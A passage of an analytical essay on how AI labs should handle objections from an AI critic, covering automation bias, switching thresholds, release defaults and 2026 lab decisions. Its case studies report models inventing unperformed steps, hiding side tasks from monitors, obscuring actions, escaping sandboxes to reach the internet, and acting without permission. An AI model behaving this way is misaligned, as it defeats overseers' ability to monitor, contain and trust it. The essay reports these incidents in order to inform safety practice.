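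The bias can also be much weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tissue samples were above a threshold, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) introduced one. Time pressure did not make the introduced mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

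*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The difference may partly be due to who took part and what they had to do. The bias was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs, and several of the studies that found it had used online workers with no stake in the answer. This is encouraging for a lab, because the people who read the AI's criticism know their field and care about the result.

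*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. A researcher can check an objection about a training script by reading the script, but cannot check an objection to how the whole agenda divides up the alignment problem in this way. Researchers are therefore most likely to defer to the objections that would lead to the largest changes.

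Fluent writing may also make a lab more likely to overreact to an AI system's criticism. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) asserts that fluent explanations make AI advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a similar concern plausible, but notes that the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026, suggests that the quantity of claims may matter more to persuasion than the style. It reports four preregistered studies with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters, who had chosen the policies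 and spent about eight hours on paid research, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Of these debaters, 43 came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They still did worse than the AI by 4.1 points. The difference disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and to replies of about 50 words. Without these limits, it wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited.

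The number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so a confident tone does not seem to explain its advantage. In a separate study, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

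The comparison with a research lab is loose, because Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade and tested it on paid survey participants. The AI's advantage over people was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later.

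A critic's errors can be convincing even if nobody instructed it to persuade. Training on human approval may be enough to make them convincing, for the reason Bowkis and colleagues give. A critic may also have aims that the lab does not share, and raise objections that serve those aims.

The lab can easily make its readers harder to mislead. It could first show them each objection as a single claim of about 50 words, along with the test that would take the fewest resources. This could weaken a sound objection that needs a long argument, so readers should be able to open the full text once they have written down a probability that the claim is true. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also cites findings that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than working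 it out alone. If readers can't easily check an explanation, it may only make a bad objection more convincing.

The lab could also show readers how accurate the critic has been. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors reviewed cases with ChatGPT's advice, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the ratings together, so it is unclear which one helped. Ratings from other models would be less useful to a lab if those models made the same mistakes as its critic.

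### When people stop listening

People can also trust an algorithm too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five forecasting experiments. In most of them, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, in most experiments their own. The model was more accurate in every experiment, but people who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was generally true even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the number who chose the person.

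If a critic raises three false alarms in every review, its readers could therefore give up on it too early. The researchers who wrote the plan may be especially quick to do so. Dietvorst and colleagues, who were cautious about comparing separate experiments, noticed that people rejected the model more often when the alternative was their own forecast than when it was a stranger's.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output even slightly. A small amount of control may help in the lab too, which is another reason to let the lead of the criticised work improve the test of an objection.

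A lab cannot assume that reducing one bias will also reduce the other. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young people who had attended university to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice and could change their answers. When an AI system's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the other participants about 18%. But both groups failed to switch after correct AI advice in about 45% of all the trials analysed. The paper counts this as aversion, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but no more willing to follow correct advice.

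Researchers' trust in an AI critic probably also depends on the subject of the criticism. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which combines 440 results on consumers, found that aversion to AI was small on average but depended strongly on context. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not need to be tailored to an individual. Researchers may therefore trust an AI critic too much about code and too little about which research is worth doing.

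A lab can find out whether its readers accept too many objections or too few by adding to their list some objections it already knows to be right or wrong, after telling them that it will sometimes do this. If readers accept 8 of 20 wrong objections and reject 2 of 20 right ones, the lab should worry more about overreacting than underreacting. If the numbers are reversed, further limits on change would make things worse.

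### Ways to limit changes

One way to avoid an unnecessary change is to try it on a small scale while the rest of the team continues as before. Suppose the lab has no quick test of whether written reasoning is misleading. Two of its ten alignment researchers could start on the fourth sub-problem for two months, which would use 0.4 months of the whole team's time. If the flaw is real, the other eight will waste 1.6 months' worth of team time while they wait. With a 43% probability of a flaw, and a small project that always gives the right answer, the expected loss is

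0.4 + 0.43 × (1.6 + 4) ≈ 2.8 months,

compared with 4 months for changing at once. The small project has to be right about 71% of the time to be worth running at all. It may fall short of this, since two people can fail at something that ten would have managed. The result might then count against the new direction when the only problem was a lack of people.

A lab can also reserve a fixed share of its effort for testing assumptions that critics have challenged. The main agenda then loses no more than this share, however many objections arrive. With a reserve of 10%, one of the ten researchers would always be doing this work. In three months that provides 0.3 months of team time, enough for exactly one test like the hint test. If a review produces three or four objections that need such a test, most will have to wait, so the lab should begin with the test most likely to change a major decision.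 The reserve slows the main agenda even when no objection has merit. Managers may also be tempted to send objections to the reserve to avoid dealing with them.

A minimum period between major changes gives the lab time to see whether a change has worked. If the lab replaces its decomposition in January and again in March, it will learn little about the January version. The lab might allow one change to the decomposition or the goal every six months, but let experiments change at any time. It can then consider the accumulated objections together, and may find that one change answers several of them. The wait also gives people time to reconsider an argument that impressed them at first. But a sound objection that arrives just after a change will wait six months, and if the change was itself a mistake, the lab will be stuck with it for just as long.

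Finally, a lab can require more evidence to change its agenda than to keep a change it has already made. In the running example, an unnecessary fourth sub-problem would lose 4 months and a necessary one would save 6, which gives the 40% threshold. Suppose that any switch, in either direction, takes one more month while people change projects and restart half-finished work. If p is the probability of a flaw, the lab should make the change when

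6p − 4(1 − p) > 1, or p > 50%,

and change back when

4(1 − p) − 6p > 1, or p < 30%.

Between 30% and 50%, the lab should keep whichever agenda it has, because the expected improvement is worth less than the month it would take to switch.

The next table applies this to an invented sequence of evidence. After the critic's objection, the lab runs a monthly test that is right only 60% of the time. A bad result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a clean result divides them by 1.5. "New" means the lab has added the fourth sub-problem.

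| Month | Evidence | Probability of a flaw | Agenda with one threshold at 40% | Agenda with thresholds of 50% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Critic's objection | 43% | New | Old |
| 1 | Clean | 33% | Old | Old |
| 2 | Bad | 43% | New | Old |
| 3 | Clean | 33% | Old | Old |
| 4 | Bad | 43% | New | Old |
| 5 | Bad | 53% | New | New |
| 6 | Clean | 43% | New | New |
| 7 | Clean | 33% | Old | New |
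| 8 | Bad | 43% | New | New |
| 9 | Bad | 53% | New | New |
| 10 | Bad | 63% | New | New |

With one threshold, the lab switches seven times and loses seven months to switching, while with two it switches once and loses one month. If the flaw is real, however, the lab with two thresholds spends five months on the old agenda instead of three. It loses 0.6 months of work for each month on the old agenda (the 6 months at stake spread over ten), so it loses 1.2 months from the two extra months. That is much less than the six months it saves on switching in this example, but the delay could matter more if the evidence came slowly.

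The gap between the thresholds also means that two labs with the same evidence may reasonably act differently. At 43%, a lab that has already added the sub-problem should keep it, but a lab that has not should wait.

### What switching costs imply for long projects

In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit modelled the same problem for a firm that must decide whether to enter or leave a market when both are costly and the market price moves unpredictably. He found that the price at which the firm should enter is much higher than the price at which it should leave, and that even small switching costs produce a wide gap between the two. Waiting is valuable because the firm can see where the price goes before it commits. The thresholds of 50% and 30% leave out this value because they are set as if each decision were the last. A lab that expects good evidence soon should probably set them further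 apart.

A related theory concerns how to divide time between projects whose value is uncertain. In the 1970s John Gittins showed that when switching carries no penalty and the projects are independent, the best policy is to score each project on its own prospects and always work on the one with the highest score. In 1994 Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved that no such scoring rule is always best once switching carries a penalty. A lab therefore needs more than evidence that the critic's alternative is a little more promising than the current agenda. It also has to ask how long it would stay with the alternative, because an advantage that lasts two months may not make up for the disruption.

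The amount of work left matters for the same reason. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for a partly finished project, assuming that the months at stake shrink in proportion to the work left but a switch still takes one month.

| Work remaining | Change if the probability of a flaw is above | Change back if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50% | 30% |
| Half | 60% | 20% |
| A fifth | 90% | Never |

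A lab should therefore run its critic and try the most doubtful alternatives near the start of a long project, when there is still time to benefit from a better plan. It can also make switching less disruptive by reviewing major changes just after an experiment ends, before people start something new. Keeping one or two people on the old line of work makes it easier to return to, but leaves fewer people for the new one.

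This calculation includes only the work that remains. If a lab has already spent two years on a method, that is a reason to continue only if it means there is less left to do.

These models make assumptions that do not hold for a research agenda. Gittins assumed that a project does not change while nobody works on it, but other groups may solve a lab's neglected sub-problem or show that it is hopeless. The table also counts only wasted research time. A flaw that would make the finished results misleading does as much harm in the last month of the project as in the first, so the 90% threshold would be far too high for such a flaw.

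### Objections that should not have to wait

All of these devices favour the lab's existing agenda. If the probability of a flaw settles at 45%, a lab that started with the old agenda will keep it indefinitely, even though it would have chosen the other one if starting afresh. Managers who dislike an objection can use a waiting period, or ask for one more small project, to avoid acting on it. And when an agenda is badly wrong, sound objections to it may keep arriving, so a lab that responds to a stream of criticism with more restraint could be making its worst mistake.

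This is a strong argument, particularly since there appears to be no documented case of a lab changing its alignment agenda too often because of AI criticism. The case for the devices rests instead on arithmetic and on experiments with doctors, cadets and survey participants. Labs do have a record of leaving objections unresolved. A lab should therefore apply the devices only to changes that take a lot of money or work to make and to reverse, and record each objection they delay. If many of the delayed objections turn out to be right, the waiting period is too long or the threshold for changing is too high.

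Some kinds of objection should bypass the devices altogether:

1. **A safeguard already in use is failing.** If the critic reports that the monitor does not read messages between copies of the model, someone should check that day.
2. **The lab is about to do something it cannot undo.** For example, a critic may object that a planned training run would penalise the model for what it writes in its reasoning. Putting off the run for a week is easy to reverse, but a model that has learned to hide its intentions may be hard to correct.
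3. **A person can settle the objection by looking.** A wrong label or a revealing file name needs fixing, and nobody has to estimate a probability first.
4. **The lab's own condition for reconsidering has been met.** If it promised to review the decomposition after two repairs in a row had failed, it should hold the review even if the minimum period has months to run.

An objection need not convince everyone to bypass these limits, but it still has to go to the people with authority over the decision. They should respond with the smallest step that removes the immediate danger, such as adding a second monitor or postponing a training run. The lab can then decide about the rest of the agenda at its normal pace.

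The exceptions can weaken the limit, because anyone who wants a quick decision will call their objection urgent, and an AI critic can do so every time. The review team should confirm that an objection qualifies for an exception before it skips the wait, and should count how often this happens. If half of all objections skip the wait, the lab no longer has much of a limit on changes.

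## Decide when a release date is near

A lab can normally wait for a test before acting on an objection, but waiting is harder when the objection arrives three weeks before a planned model release. Under that deadline, the lab tends to treat two decisions as one: whether to change the research agenda, and whether to release a model whose overall safety assessment relies on the assumption the critic has challenged.

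In the running example, the critic objects that the model's written reasoning does not reflect what the model computes. The head of research may reply, correctly, that nobody can set up a fourth sub-problem in three weeks, and the meeting may treat this as a reason to release. Or the executives may decide that the model is safe enough, and everyone may then forget the objection to the agenda. Either way, the lab has accidentally settled both whether to release the model and whether to change its agenda by considering only one of those questions.

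To decide whether to release the model, the lab can set aside all evidence that depends on written reasoning and ask whether the rest justifies release. The remaining evidence may be enough if the model is too weak to do serious harm, and the lab can then release it and still change the agenda for the sake of stronger models. If the agenda is sound but the lab hasn't had time to run the relabelled probe on this model, it should keep the agenda and hold the release.

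Postponing decisions about the agenda until after a release does not work when releases are frequent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a July memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly". If a lab releases a model every four weeks, a six-week test will always run past at least one release date. The lab therefore needs to schedule agenda reviews separately from releases.

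### What a week of delay may cost

The hint test in the running example uses 0.3 months of the whole team's time, and two of the ten researchers could finish it in about six weeks. At a 43% probability of a flaw, the test saves 1.8 months in expectation, or 1.5 after its own cost. That figure treats waiting as free. Spread over six weeks, it justifies waiting only if each week of delay costs less than

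1.5 / 6 = 0.25 months of the team's time.

For the agenda alone, delay costs less than this. While two researchers run the test, the other eight continue with the old plan, and they waste their time if the flaw is real. A week is about 0.23 months, so the expected waste per week is

0.8 × 0.43 × 0.23 ≈ 0.08 months.

The lab should therefore test before it changes the agenda, but it need not delay the release to do so. If it does delay the release, the commercial cost of each week also counts. Executives can express that cost in research time by asking how much of the alignment team's time they would give up to release a week earlier. If they would give up more than about 0.17 months, or five days of the whole team's work, saving research time does not justify delaying the release for this test. Protecting the public from a dangerous model might still justify a delay, but that is part of the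 release decision and these figures don't include it.

Now suppose much more of the lab's work depends on written reasoning, so that L, the loss from continuing on a real flaw, is 40 months instead of 10. The test's net value falls to about 0.2 months, even though more is at stake, because a clean result would still leave an 8% chance of losing 40 months. That is an expected loss of 3.1 months, not much less than the 4 months the lab would lose by changing. Waiting would now be worthwhile only if each week of delay set the lab back by less than about 0.03 months. It sets the lab back by at least 0.08 months, so the lab should change course at once.

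This conclusion assumes that C, the cost of changing, includes any delay the change causes. If adding the fourth sub-problem would also postpone the release, and that delay would be as bad as losing 2 months of the team's time, C is 6 and the test is again worth waiting for.

| | C = 4, L = 10 | C = 4, L = 40 | C = 6, L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the best choice without a test | 4 | 4 | 6 |
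| Expected loss with a test, before paying for it | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Net value of the test | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Most that a week of delay may cost | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

A manager who wants to keep the agenda could exploit this by including a delayed release in C even when the change doesn't require one. The lab should count the delay only if the model's safety assessment needs results from the new sub-problem. The test's accuracy also matters. With L at 40 and C at 4, a test that was right 99% of the time would have a net value of about 1.8, and it would be reasonable to wait six weeks for it.

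### Rules for objections still open on the day

Some objections will still be unresolved on the release date, however well the lab estimates the downsides of delay. The lab can decide in advance what happens then if nobody acts, and this default determines who has to persuade the others.

Two recent examples put that burden on opposite sides. OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August 2026, and a process flagged by a security alert now stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately would make it very hard for the government to halt a training run. The government would have to prove to a court that the risk was imminent and that no lesser measure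 would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved the whole case again.

OpenAI's rule stops the work when there is doubt, while the draft law lets it continue. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving broad discretion to an administration that has been hostile to it, and the company has said it will rewrite part of the draft. But the example shows how much a default can matter. If the government had ordered a halt to run a six-week test, it would have had three days after the result to get the halt renewed.

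A lab has a choice of three defaults for a release.

| Default | Who benefits | How people could abuse it | A limit on the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the release | The public, and the lab's rivals | Someone raises a weak objection late in order to block the release | Only objections that the review team considers material can hold a release |
| Release with narrower access | The lab and the customers it selects | The lab keeps adding customers while the objection stays open | The lab writes down the permitted users and uses beforehand |
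| Release and record the debt with a date | The lab and all its customers | The date passes and the lab sets another | Access narrows automatically if the lab misses the date |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy models with a high level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. This resembles holding a release by default, although OpenAI's leaders can reject the safety group's recommendations and so decide whether a concern still counts. Such a rule can also discourage researchers from writing down doubts that would hold up their colleagues' launch. An automated critic can produce objections with almost no effort, so a lab that held its release for every one would in effect give the critic a veto.

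Narrowing outside access works only if the harm grows with the number of outside users. That is often true of misuse, but a model can sabotage research inside the lab before release, and limits on internal access address that risk more directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company imposed such limits. During internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused staff access, then restored it to a limited extent after building new evaluations and monitoring.

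Recording a debt is similar to what AI companies call iterative deployment, in which they release a system and strengthen its safeguards as problems emerge. David Robinson, who helped to draft OpenAI's framework and has since left the company, argued in *The Atlantic* that this is no longer good enough for increasingly powerful systems. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his criticism alongside OpenAI's reply that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to slow down. Debts also accumulate. If a lab makes 12 releases in a year, and each leaves one open objection with an independent 5% chance of concealing a serious flaw, the probability of at least one serious flaw is

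1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The lab can choose between the defaults by setting aside the challenged assumption and checking whether the remaining evidence still supports release. If it does, the lab can go ahead with the release and record that it still has to resolve the criticism. If it doesn't, but narrower access would reduce the harm in question, the lab can restrict access. Otherwise it should hold the release.

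If the model doesn't write out its reasoning, the lab in the running example can't use its monitor, has reason to doubt its probe, and has judges who can check only some of the model's work. The lab could still release a model that answers customers' questions and can do little serious harm, but it would have to address the unresolved problems when the hint test ends. If the model will run experiments inside the lab with little supervision, the lab should delay its release and also withhold it from its own researchers.

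### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. It changed this for Claude Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had improved so much during training that a misaligned version could do damage from inside the company's systems. The model's system card, published in April 2026, describes a 24-hour review that had to finish before the model could act as an agent in internal tools such as Claude Code.

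During the review, only a small group could use the model. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They gave the model a week's worth of employees' real requests to coding agents, ran automated audits, and tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that define it. They also checked whether it was concealing dangerous abilities. Research leaders considered the combined findings before allowing wider use.

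The review found no sign of consistent misaligned goals, and the model went into internal use on 24 February. The team noticed that the model sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. But the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in monitored internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during that use, nearly all involving early versions. In some, the model took reckless shortcuts or tried to obscure what it had done.

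Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The automated auditor could not easily imitate the very long sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. Because only a few testers had access to the model, it was used in a narrower range of situations. The short window also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

Rare behaviour would have been hard to find anyway. Anthropic's later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability p, a team needs to examine about 3/p completions. That is at least 30,000 completions for attempts to get around restrictions and 1.5 million for clear dishonesty. A second day of the same tests might have added little, because they seldom created the conditions in which the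 behaviour occurs.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) admits errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic judged these errors tolerable for this model but wrote that more capable models would need greater rigour. It still thinks the 24-hour review was worth having and plans to repeat it for future models, after rehearsing on earlier versions and with more tests inside the tools that employees use.

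Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before deployment cannot be the main means of control. They would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use. The incidents support this view, since monitoring found what the review had missed. But this model's severe incidents happened in the first stage of deployment, so a lab still needs some check before that stage begins. OpenAI now has one too, an alignment evaluation that it made compulsory for GPT-6 Astra before broader internal use.

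A one-day check is a poor way to settle an objection to the research agenda. The team's task was to recommend whether to go ahead, and it would have had little time to notice if several of the dozen assessments had depended on one mistaken assumption.

### What made labs stop, and what made one promise less

Anthropic introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day that Mythos Preview entered internal use, though the shared date may be a coincidence. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on what its rivals are doing, so it has to weigh an objection that might once have stopped a model against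 the argument that stopping would not help.

OpenAI stopped or withheld work at least four times in 2026, including its pause in internal access to the long-running model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives two reasons for another pause: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI halted its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

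In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

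OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found separate weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

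During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model had regressed, being less honest about what it had and had not done and pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users.

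| Decision in 2026 | What triggered it | Reported part played by AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reviews Mythos Preview for 24 hours | A jump in ability during training | Ran automated audits |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Concern about falling behind competitors | None |
| OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-running model | Failures that its evaluations had not captured | None as a critic |
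| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra's cyber abilities | None as a critic |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | A research model reaches the internet | Tested the containment during the pause |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results for honesty and for staying within authorised limits | None as a critic |

No published account attributes any of these decisions to an AI critic's objection. The closest case is Claude's reported remark on time pressure in its review of the Opus 4.7 assessment, but it is not publicly known whether that remark affected the schedule.

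The agents that tested OpenAI's containment led to changes within days. Their findings were easy to confirm, because an agent either reaches the internet or does not. An objection that three research methods share a doubtful assumption comes with no such demonstration, so a lab under time pressure will find it much easier to put off. The lab therefore has good reason to ask its critic to turn objections into demonstrations where possible. For example, the critic could produce a case in which the model completes a planted harmful task while its written reasoning looks innocent.

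### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

On 29 September 2026, while its training was still paused, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the risks of a frontier training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover alignment, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, but not deployment. Mowshowitz lists further elements, including recorded dissents, a way to pause or reverse a run, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

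By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to outside users. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

The plan's main advantage is its timing. Before a run begins, the lab has no finished model to sell, so an objection meets less resistance than it would just before a launch. Objections can also be raised as recorded dissents. A lab could include an AI critic's objections this way if a staff member agreed to put each one forward, although OpenAI has not announced such an arrangement.

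One guideline directly relevant to the running example is OpenAI's recommendation that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, so that the model does not learn to write reasoning just to score well. This removes one cause of misleading reasoning, but it does not show that the reasoning reflects what the model computes. According to the November post, effective monitoring depends on how much a model reveals in its reasoning and actions. OpenAI also uses several layers of protection so that it does not rely on any one of them. Sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment, would still work if written reasoning turned out to be misleading, but much of the monitoring might not.

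*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as holding only for a given context. For a training run, that context includes the sandbox and its network connections, which can change without anyone intending it. In the September incident, a safety case that assumed the model had no internet access would have been wrong from the moment the model found the configuration error. So after approval at the start of a run, someone must keep checking that the conditions in the case still hold.

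Mowshowitz thinks the full list of measures would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would add the board and members of the technical staff to the three approvers, who are all senior managers. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted misdeed as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

The plan does even less to test the agenda itself. A run can satisfy every condition while the lab neglects an important sub-problem, because the safety case concerns the risks of that run. The outside assessors at OpenAI may come closer to testing the agenda. According to Mowshowitz's post on embedded evaluators, Apollo Research will spend four months examining four claims that complement OpenAI's safety cases. One claim is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards, which is close to the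 assumption the critic challenges in the running example. OpenAI will probably want to release models before the four months are over, while that claim is still unresolved, so it will need a default.

### The argument from competition

The usual argument against delaying a release is that rivals will not delay theirs. If a careful lab holds a model for six weeks while a less careful one releases something equally capable, the public faces much the same danger, but the careful lab loses revenue and perhaps some of its influence over how the industry handles safety. Amodei has defended Anthropic's place at the frontier partly with this argument.

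According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful developers do not suffer for their caution. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. AiNews quotes a 2025 clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises rigorous checks first.

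Every lab can make this argument about its competitors, and if they all do, none of them waits. The argument is also much weaker for a lab that is ahead. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had a clear lead and could hold back its next large models until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up sooner. Robinson's criticism is broader. He thinks AI labs need care comparable to that taken at nuclear power plants and busy airports, and that OpenAI falls short because it rushes from one launch to the next.

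The argument also applies far more to releases than to research agendas. Changing what ten alignment researchers study does not delay a product unless the product's safety assessment depends on their results. If the head of research cites a competitor's launch as a reason to keep the agenda, someone should ask which release the change would postpone and for how long.

For a release, the lab can include competition in the weekly cost of delay. Before any objection arrives, it should write down that figure and its estimate of how many weeks it is ahead of competitors. It can check the figure against past decisions. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it accepted extra monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first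 stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which is as long as the hint test would take, though Anthropic says the delay had nothing to do with safety incidents.

A 43% probability of a flaw is weaker evidence than the demonstrated failures OpenAI was responding to, and a lab might reasonably refuse to give up a two-week lead because of it. But the lab could still have two researchers run the test while it released the model under whatever restrictions the remaining evidence supported.
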